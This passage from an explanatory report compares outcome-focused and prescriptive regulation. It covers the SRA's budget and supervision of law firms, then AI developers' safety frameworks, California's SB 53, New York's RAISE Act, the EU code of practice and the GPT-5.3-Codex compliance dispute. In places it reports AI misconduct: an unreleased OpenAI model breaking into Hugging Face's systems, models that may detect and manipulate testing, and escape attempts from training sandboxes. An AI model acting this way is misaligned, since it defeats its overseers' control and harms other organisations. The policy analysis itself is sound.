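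The extra money will also pay for fewer new staff than the £8.1 million in the table suggests, because the SRA had already begun recruiting. Its forecast staff costs for 2025–26 were £63.3 million, £5.3 million below the new budget. If pay rises by 3% and each new employee costs £70,000, the money left after the pay rise would cover about 50 people. The SRA wants more staff in investigations, risk and data, but also in complaints, finance, IT and human resources.

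The SRA's consultation on its budget and business plan drew 72 written responses. The Law Society said the increase was not clearly enough justified and risked putting unsustainable pressure on firms, and asked the SRA to show that it had tried all reasonable ways to control costs. Some sole practitioners said they would have to close. The Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents clients' interests, worried that higher fees could drive solicitors out of legal aid and high-street work and so harm poorer clients. Most members of the public in three focus groups thought the increase reasonable, although three groups are weak evidence of what clients in general think.

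The SRA kept the £25 million increase but changed how it divides contributions to the compensation fund, so that individuals pay 70% of the total instead of half. Each firm would pay £2,170, compared with about £3,600 under an equal split, which should help small firms. The change does not answer the Law Society's question about costs. That question is fair when a regulator has just overspent, even though the Law Society's members have an interest in lower fees.

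### Why outcome-focused rules cost more to supervise

An outcome-focused rule can be cheaper to write than a detailed one, but the regulator then has to check whether thousands of firms have chosen methods that work. The SRA's budget does not list drafting and supervision costs separately, so it does not show how much spending has moved from drafting to supervision.

To enforce the rule on who can supervise a law firm, the SRA can check its records to see whether somebody at the firm has three years in practice. Checking whether the firm supervises its junior staff well would take much longer. If an inspector needed four days to read a sample of files, interview staff and write a report, visiting all 9,000 firms each year would take 36,000 days, or 180 inspectors working 200 days each. Twenty inspectors could visit only 1,000 firms a year.

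So the regulator needs good data to choose which 1,000 firms to visit. Its inspectors also have to recognise bad supervision, and their managers have to judge which problems are serious enough to act on. People with these skills are harder to recruit than staff who only need to check a date.

Misconduct reports and supervision draw on the same staff. The 45% rise in reports between 2022 and 2025 gave the SRA about 5,100 more to assess each year. A regulator can postpone a visit to a firm that nobody has complained about, but it has to deal with each report. In its fee application, the SRA said it had coped in the short term by diverting resources, and that the pressure made it more likely to miss something.

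The SRA now plans to streamline its investigations and move some of the staff time this saves into supervision. How much time it saves depends on how many reports it receives. If it cuts the work on each report by 20% but receives 25% more reports, it saves no time overall. Its higher threshold for opening investigations should free staff more reliably, but could exclude serious cases that look minor at first, as some of the reports about PM Law did.

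### How a regulator can track its own capacity

The simplest way to measure capacity is to compare incoming work with the staff available to do it. In the *olc business plan and budget 2026 27*, the Legal Ombudsman expects 17,675 complaints in 2026–27, 25% more than the year before, and plans to resolve between 11,047 and 11,862, at least 29% more. But it will have only 3.9 more operational staff than it budgeted for the previous year, for a total of 315.1, so nearly all the increase has to come from resolving cases faster. Even then, it expects clients to be waiting roughly 330 to 390 days at the end of the year.

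A board can use figures like these to see what it can expect for its money and how ambitious its assumptions are, but they are less useful for judging quality. The Ombudsman plans to cut the cost of each resolved case by 22%, to £1,796, but a regulator can also lower that figure by rushing difficult cases. The board should therefore check a sample of decisions alongside the cost.

A staff count would also miss a lack of skill, which was part of the problem in the PM Law case. The SRA says a lack of dedicated senior expertise "has prevented effective and timely regulatory work". A skills audit would start with the work the regulator expects to do, such as tracing money through a group of companies, and test how many staff can do it. Asking staff to rate their own skills would be cheaper but much less reliable.

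A regulator should also decide how it will judge new spending before it spends the money. The SRA has said it will decide how to measure the impact of its risk and data programme as the programme develops. This makes improvement harder to show, because there may be no earlier figure to compare with. The SRA could record now how long it takes to act on a first serious warning, and measure this again a year later.

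Finally, a regulator can create capacity by stopping some of its work. For 2026–27 the SRA has paused work on tools that help clients compare law firms, and dropped further work on taking over the regulation of chartered legal executives. The first decision has a drawback, since clients who cannot compare firms are more likely to choose a bad one. But announcing a pause lets people object to it, whereas an overloaded regulator that stops nothing will neglect some work without telling anyone.

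Lloyd heard that the LSB had taken on more than it could manage, and that projects tended to continue after it had formally made them a lower priority. The LSB monitors its work through monthly reports from project teams and quarterly performance reports, which go to its board and the ministry before publication. Lloyd thought its performance indicators were underdeveloped and did not consistently measure outcomes. He also found that junior staff had no formal way to raise concerns about priorities with senior managers, although they may be the first to notice that a project meant to be paused is still taking up their time.

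### New money for the SRA and the same money for the LSB

When the Legal Services Board approved the SRA's fee increase, it said it would not judge success "simply by whether the additional money has been spent". The SRA will find it difficult to show results in the first year because so much of the increase is going into reserves, which may prevent a crisis later but will not make a noticeable difference to clients in 2027.

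Lloyd, by contrast, expected the LSB to pay for new skills from its existing budget, partly by shrinking its policy team. But he wrote on the expectation that the LSB would make changes within that budget, so his recommendation is not evidence that the budget is large enough.

The two positions can be reconciled, because the SRA cannot choose how many reports it receives, while the LSB chooses much of its policy work. Reassigning staff is also quicker than persuading the profession to pay for more. However, a policy specialist may not be able to examine a regulator's financial investigations, and the LSB must meet legal deadlines for approving rules and fees whatever its priorities.

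The LSB had planned to cut its 2026–27 budget by 0.5%, but after PM Law collapsed it approved an increase of 1.7%, to £5.812 million, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Services Board reverses plan to reduce budget*. The new budget pays for a director of regulatory oversight. The LSB kept the increase below inflation partly by halving its spending on outside lawyers. It could lose that saving if it has to take further enforcement action against the SRA, since legal advice accounted for nearly half of the budget increase it sought for 2025–26.

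The £10.3 million that the SRA is adding to its reserves is almost twice what the LSB spends in a year. If moving staff is not enough, a 20% increase in the LSB's budget would cost each lawyer only about £6 a year. But the amount solicitors pay has just risen sharply, and they could reasonably ask the LSB for the same proof of results that it wants from the SRA.

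## Whether AI developers' safety frameworks should set outcomes or detailed rules

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have no professional regulator like the SRA, so each writes its own safety framework. The framework sets out the capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it then applies. It is more like the plan that each American meat plant had to write for its own production line than a profession's code of conduct. But AI developers mostly check their own frameworks, whereas government inspectors checked the meat plants' plans. Several laws now give frameworks some force, though the companies still choose most of what goes into them.

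### The parts of a framework

A framework usually has four parts. Capability thresholds describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, and tests, often called evaluations, estimate whether a model has them. If it does, the company applies safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or security against theft of its weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). Governance provisions determine who judges the results and who can change the framework.

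Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Above that threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. The chief executive and the staff member in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether Anthropic has assessed the risks adequately.

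OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, and management decides. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

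The clauses below come from Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve frameworks that quotes Google DeepMind's.

| Developer | Clause | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones | Outcome-focused |
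| Anthropic | Seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on each report about risks | Process |
| Anthropic | Publish such a report "every 3-6 months" | Prescriptive |
| Anthropic | Make the reports "direct, candid, and informative" | Principle |
| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" the risks of severe harm | Outcome-focused |
| OpenAI | Hold "a safety review" before a model advances to the next stage | Process |
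| OpenAI | Train frontier models with "no live internet access" | Prescriptive |
| Google DeepMind | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | None, because it requires nothing |

Most of Anthropic's precise clauses concern paperwork. An outsider can easily check whether a report appeared within six months, but will struggle to check whether the safeguards it describes are good enough. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could miss the same things the LSB missed at the SRA. OpenAI's outcomes are no easier to check. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for its safeguards against misuse.

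Even a numerical threshold can depend on judgement. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. If the effective scale of models normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed of progress means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Somebody still has to estimate the normal rate and how much of the increase is due to AI. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

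For the most serious risks, Anthropic recommends that every developer "make a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This combines a process rule, the duty to produce an argument, with an outcome that the argument must support. Developers can choose their own methods, but Anthropic concedes that they may have very different ideas of a good argument.

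### Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It was fairly prescriptive and required, for example, tests every three months. In a review a year later, the company found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, among other small lapses (Anthropic (2026)). The company extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also replaced some of the detail with requirements it called "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

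Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the policy's main promise that if a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security before that security was ready, "we will pause training". Version 3.0 removed this promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in only two situations: when it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, or when all its competitors at that level have shown that they can contain the risks and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Otherwise it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

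Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that governments had been slow to act and that one company alone could not provide some of the strongest safeguards. The research institute RAND has described security that could stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

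Anthropic had also found its thresholds ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say another of the company's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a real flaw, but it comes from letting the company judge its own models, so having an outsider judge them would fix it without removing the pause.

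Critics objected most to the broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that people had relied on it when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits the risk will attract less scrutiny than a broken promise would have. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own frameworks. But they favoured the change on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on its overall risk.

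Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The warning had become broader over time. According to Williams and Freund, the policy's first version allowed looser safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", while the second allowed them whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky's defence is accurate, but it largely concedes the critics' point, because Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw its promise to pause when competitors were not pausing, which is when such a promise matters most.

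### What is lost when the author can change the rule

The same rewrite also dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, which shows the problem more clearly. If a model crossed it, the old policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgment depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and kept only a much higher threshold.

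Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it faced some scrutiny. It may have been right that the threshold was badly designed. But an outsider cannot tell whether the company removed the threshold because it was a poor measure or because a model was about to cross it.

The SRA needs the LSB's approval to change most of its rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, so the public can at least see what it has removed. The LSB's approval is a limited check, but it means that before relaxing a rule, a regulator has to explain why to a body that can reject the change.

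Other developers have also revised their frameworks at awkward times. In 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The next month OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

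A rewrite can also make a framework stricter. When OpenAI announced this one, it had already paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was also adding monitoring, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports increased its use of computing power by about 20%. So a voluntary framework can affect what a company does, even at considerable expense, but only while the company's leaders want it to.

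### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues tried to measure how much AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

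Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the framework addresses the criterion. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
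| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. That score is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. The gap is widest in governance, where the methods already exist in other industries. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

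No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already listed, and all scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. The second gap makes an outcome-focused rule very hard to enforce, because a duty to keep risk "acceptable" means little until somebody defines the term.

The scores have several limits. They measure what the documents contain, and a company can do more or less than it writes down. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing a report on its evaluations, although its framework had committed it to sharing the results. A company can also score well by setting a threshold, even one too high to be useful. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which predates the loss of the pause.

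The scoring favors firm wording, but it does not measure how prescriptive a framework is, because a company can commit firmly to an outcome. A low score does often mean that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had broken its own rules.

### Principles first and detailed rules later

Schuett and colleagues proposed that governments start by requiring frontier developers to follow broad principles of safe development, with detailed rules only where governments already know enough to write them. They also recommended that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up the regulators' expertise. They thought the requirements should then probably become more detailed over time.

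The proposal rests on seven assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly; many safety practices are new; developers are best placed to improve those practices; but developers' interests differ from the public's; regulators have limited expertise and information; they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules; and developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants. Schuett and his colleagues accept that if some of these assumptions are wrong, a regulator may need more detailed rules from the start.

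The last assumption seems to hold. A sole practitioner may not be able to afford advice on what a principle means, but Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in a recent funding round, can. The rewrite of its policy also supports the assumption about interests, since Anthropic says competition limits what it can promise.

The assumption about what regulators do well is more doubtful. The SRA easily wrote a rule that investigators must confirm balances with the bank, but found it much harder to judge whether PM Law's finances made sense. Assessing a safety framework is probably harder still, because the developer knows far more about its model than any inspector does. But the bank rule failed to catch the fraud, so a regulator that cannot assess a company well may not write good rules for it either.

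A government that follows the proposal should fund and recruit supervisors before the principles take effect. Close oversight depends on expertise the regulator does not yet have, so the principles might otherwise apply for years before anyone can supervise compliance properly. The FSA had broad principles but supervised Northern Rock too little, and New Zealand gave builders freedom before it had reliable checks.

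### The cost comparison with only twelve developers

Kaplow's cost formula at first seems to support starting with principles. The expense of writing a detailed rule is easier to justify when more firms have to apply it, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

Suppose a regulator can either require developers to test new models "thoroughly" for dangerous capabilities or write a detailed testing protocol, which would take a lot of research. Suppose also that twelve developers each take advice four times a year and the regulator settles one dispute. These figures are again invented.

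| Cost | "Thoroughly" | Detailed protocol | Effect of choosing the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, once | £200,000 | £3,200,000 | £3,000,000 more |
| Advice on 48 occasions a year | £960,000 (£20,000 each) | £480,000 (£10,000 each) | £480,000 less a year |
| Deciding one dispute a year | £500,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 less a year |

The protocol saves £680,000 a year and takes almost four and a half years to pay for itself. In the example of 6,000 law firms, a deadline for returning client money paid for itself in about nine months. Each piece of advice avoided saves 25 times as much for AI developers as for law firms, but developers need advice far less often.

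A testing protocol is also unlikely to last four years. Anthropic replaced some of its detailed testing methods after 13 months because it thought they could become outdated. If the regulator had to rewrite its protocol that often, at the same extra cost each time, each version would save about £737,000, leaving a net loss of more than £2.2 million.

However, these sums are tiny compared with the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion. If the protocol reduced the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000, it would be worth £10 million a year, far more than it costs to write. But if developers stopped looking for dangers the protocol did not mention, and this raised the chance by the same amount, it would do £10 million of harm a year. The small number of developers therefore matters much less than whether the regulator knows a method that works.

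### What a regulator could test in advance

The most important outcome is that no catastrophe happens, and nobody can measure that in advance. As with large thefts of client money, a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety. A regulator that waits to see whether developers achieve this outcome may find out too late to act.

A regulator can instead set intermediate outcomes that it can test. For client money, the best such outcome was that the account always covers what the firm owes. An equivalent for AI might be that skilled testers cannot bypass a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons in 500 hours. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the sealed systems in which it trains new ones. If an outsider ran such a test, the developer would struggle to fake the result.

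But such a test can show that a safeguard fails but cannot prove that it works. If the testers give up after 500 hours, somebody with more time or skill might still succeed. A frontier model, unlike a bank account, may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Process rules are useful for risks that tests cannot settle. A regulator could require each developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases. A safety case forces the company to state its assumptions before it releases a model, while others can still challenge them. Like any process rule, its value depends on how well someone checks it.

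Braithwaite and Braithwaite's study of nursing homes suggests a way to test whether a regulator can judge safety cases consistently. Two expert teams could read the same case separately, decide whether it was good enough, and then compare their reasons. With only twelve developers, a regulator could do this for every major model. Frequent disagreement would show that "a strong argument" was too vague to enforce, though agreement would not prove that the teams were right.

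### The case for prescription now

Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause is also a strong argument for imposing some detailed rules straight away. Anthropic said it could not bind itself while its competitors remained free. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of that difficulty, but only if each company could trust that the others were complying. Companies could check compliance with a ban on a specific act much more easily than with a duty to keep risk acceptable. OpenAI has also called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

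In finance, broad principles were most useful after harm had occurred, as in the Citigroup and misselling cases. But a regulator may have no chance to remedy the harm from an engineered pandemic, so it needs rules that change what companies do beforehand, even if some of those rules prove clumsy.

The objection that detailed rules can't suit varied work is also weaker here than in the professions, because frontier developers do much the same work. A regulator might, for example, require all of them to train frontier models with no live internet access, as OpenAI does. OpenAI adopted this practice after the Hugging Face incident and calls it "the responsible approach" given the current state of research. A regulator with few experts could check compliance, and an outside team could test it by trying to reach the internet from the training environment.

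The main danger is that a regulator prescribes the wrong thing, as New Zealand's authorities did when they accepted untreated timber. If every developer had to use the same flawed safeguard, a single weakness could affect all of them. Developers might also assume that following the list is all they have to do. These are good reasons to keep the list short and combine it with safety cases, but weak reasons to have no list. Schuett and his colleagues also accept that governments could already write some requirements as detailed rules, so they and supporters of prescription mostly disagree about how many requirements should be written that way.

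Any such list would need frequent revision. A ban on live internet access during training may become unnecessary if containment improves, or far too weak if models find other ways out. Developers will usually notice these changes first, so the regulator should listen to them. But the regulator should decide whether to change a rule, because the developer that most wants it relaxed may be the one whose next model would violate it.

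## Laws that hold AI developers to their own frameworks

A government that doesn't know what AI developers should do can still require them to set their own rules and follow them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based partly on this idea, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, for example, a large developer has to write and publish a safety framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer departs from it. The duty to write the framework is a process rule. The penalty makes the developer's own promises binding, so two companies can have quite different obligations under the same statute.

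### California's SB 53

California's first attempt, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was stricter. It passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out their recommendations. An analysis for the California Legislature called it "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

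*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. If a government writes detailed rules too early, it may be stuck with bad ones, but if it waits, it leaves the public exposed. The law makes companies disclose evidence about risks, which legislators can use to write better rules later. Schuett and colleagues made a similar case for starting with principles.

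The Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All these developers must report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new model. Only a "large" developer, whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a framework.

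The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

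The developer has to describe how it approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The Act mostly lets the developer choose its approach. For example, it requires a description of the thresholds but doesn't say where any of them should be.

A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike the SRA, it does not need an overseer's approval for the change. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about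 its compliance.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the definition of an incident is narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

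The Hugging Face break-in may therefore have fallen outside the definition, because it apparently injured nobody. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

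SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a substantial danger or a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

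The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in less than an hour. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so the total penalty for a long breach is hard to predict.

Breaches of SB 53 may be harder to find than to punish. SB 1047 included third-party audits, but SB 53 leaves them out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Wiener predicted that they might return under the next governor. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is fair,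 although Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme by February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

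The RAISE Act's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) says a "reasonable belief" is enough to trigger the duty. If somebody is in imminent danger, the limit is 24 hours, as in California.

New York also puts the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, in charge of supervision. Developers will have to register with the state, and the department can make rules, including ones that require more reporting or publication. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over frameworks, so the legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to require more detailed ones. The New York department's power could matter more than the difference in penalties, but only if the department hires people who understand AI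 well enough to use that power. New York's Act lacks California's whistleblower protections, so breaches could be harder to discover.

A federal law could also override either state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws, partly through lawsuits. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The European Union's code of practice

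The European Union's AI Act sets the main duties and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

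The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter turns "without undue delay" into deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In Kaplow's terms, the code supplies a rule for applying the Act's standard.

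The chapter also requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI is a signatory, so it must still assess manipulation, although it had downgraded that risk in its own framework. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and normally give the Commission a report on each model before putting it on the market.

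Signing is voluntary. The code works as a safe harbour, so a company that doesn't follow it must show that it meets the Act's duties in some other way. By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | European Union, AI Act and code |
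|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who decides what goes into a framework | The developer, within ten topics | The developer, with further reporting or publication rules possible | The developer, within the code's more detailed requirements if it signs |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
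| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European penalty is much larger and would be €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require providers to reduce risks or withdraw models.

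The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had said that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That year is over, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will interpret phrases such as "acceptable" risk.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

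An early dispute about a developer's compliance with SB 53 depended on one condition in a table. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with it, said this was its first launch of a model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

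The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its own framework required for such a model, and so may have broken the new law. OpenAI rejected the allegation and said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The passage is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability. It requires safeguards "against misalignment", meaning measures against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment", and gives no other condition. But the risk column beside it says that a model could defeat OpenAI's internal controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

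The Midas Project argued that High cybersecurity capability alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both capabilities. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

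The stricter reading seems better supported by the text, because the column with the requirement has no exception for models without long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still plausible, since one would expect a safeguard to address the risk described next to it. A second table in the framework doesn't settle the matter, because it calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report when a model has High capabilities, but in a row about long-range autonomy.

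If the stricter reading is right, OpenAI's system card counts against the company. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the event, and the card says that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards against internal risks. The card also describes a large monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex with standard tools, which would weaken any argument that OpenAI's internal use was not "large-scale".

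Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model did not. But it said it had no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked it, because an earlier, less capable model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

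The evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also dealt with uncertainty differently in the two cases. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had found no evidence of it. A regulator could reasonably ask why the second decision was less cautious, particularly when the company had no good test for long-range autonomy.

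The allegation is still unproven. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, but over a different incident, the Hugging Face breach.

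SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the Act has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. If the dispute reaches court, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading could therefore protect what it said about compliance, but would not necessarily excuse the missing safeguards. The court would first have to decide what the framework required, and the Act has no rule on who should benefit from an ambiguity.

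### The incentive to promise less

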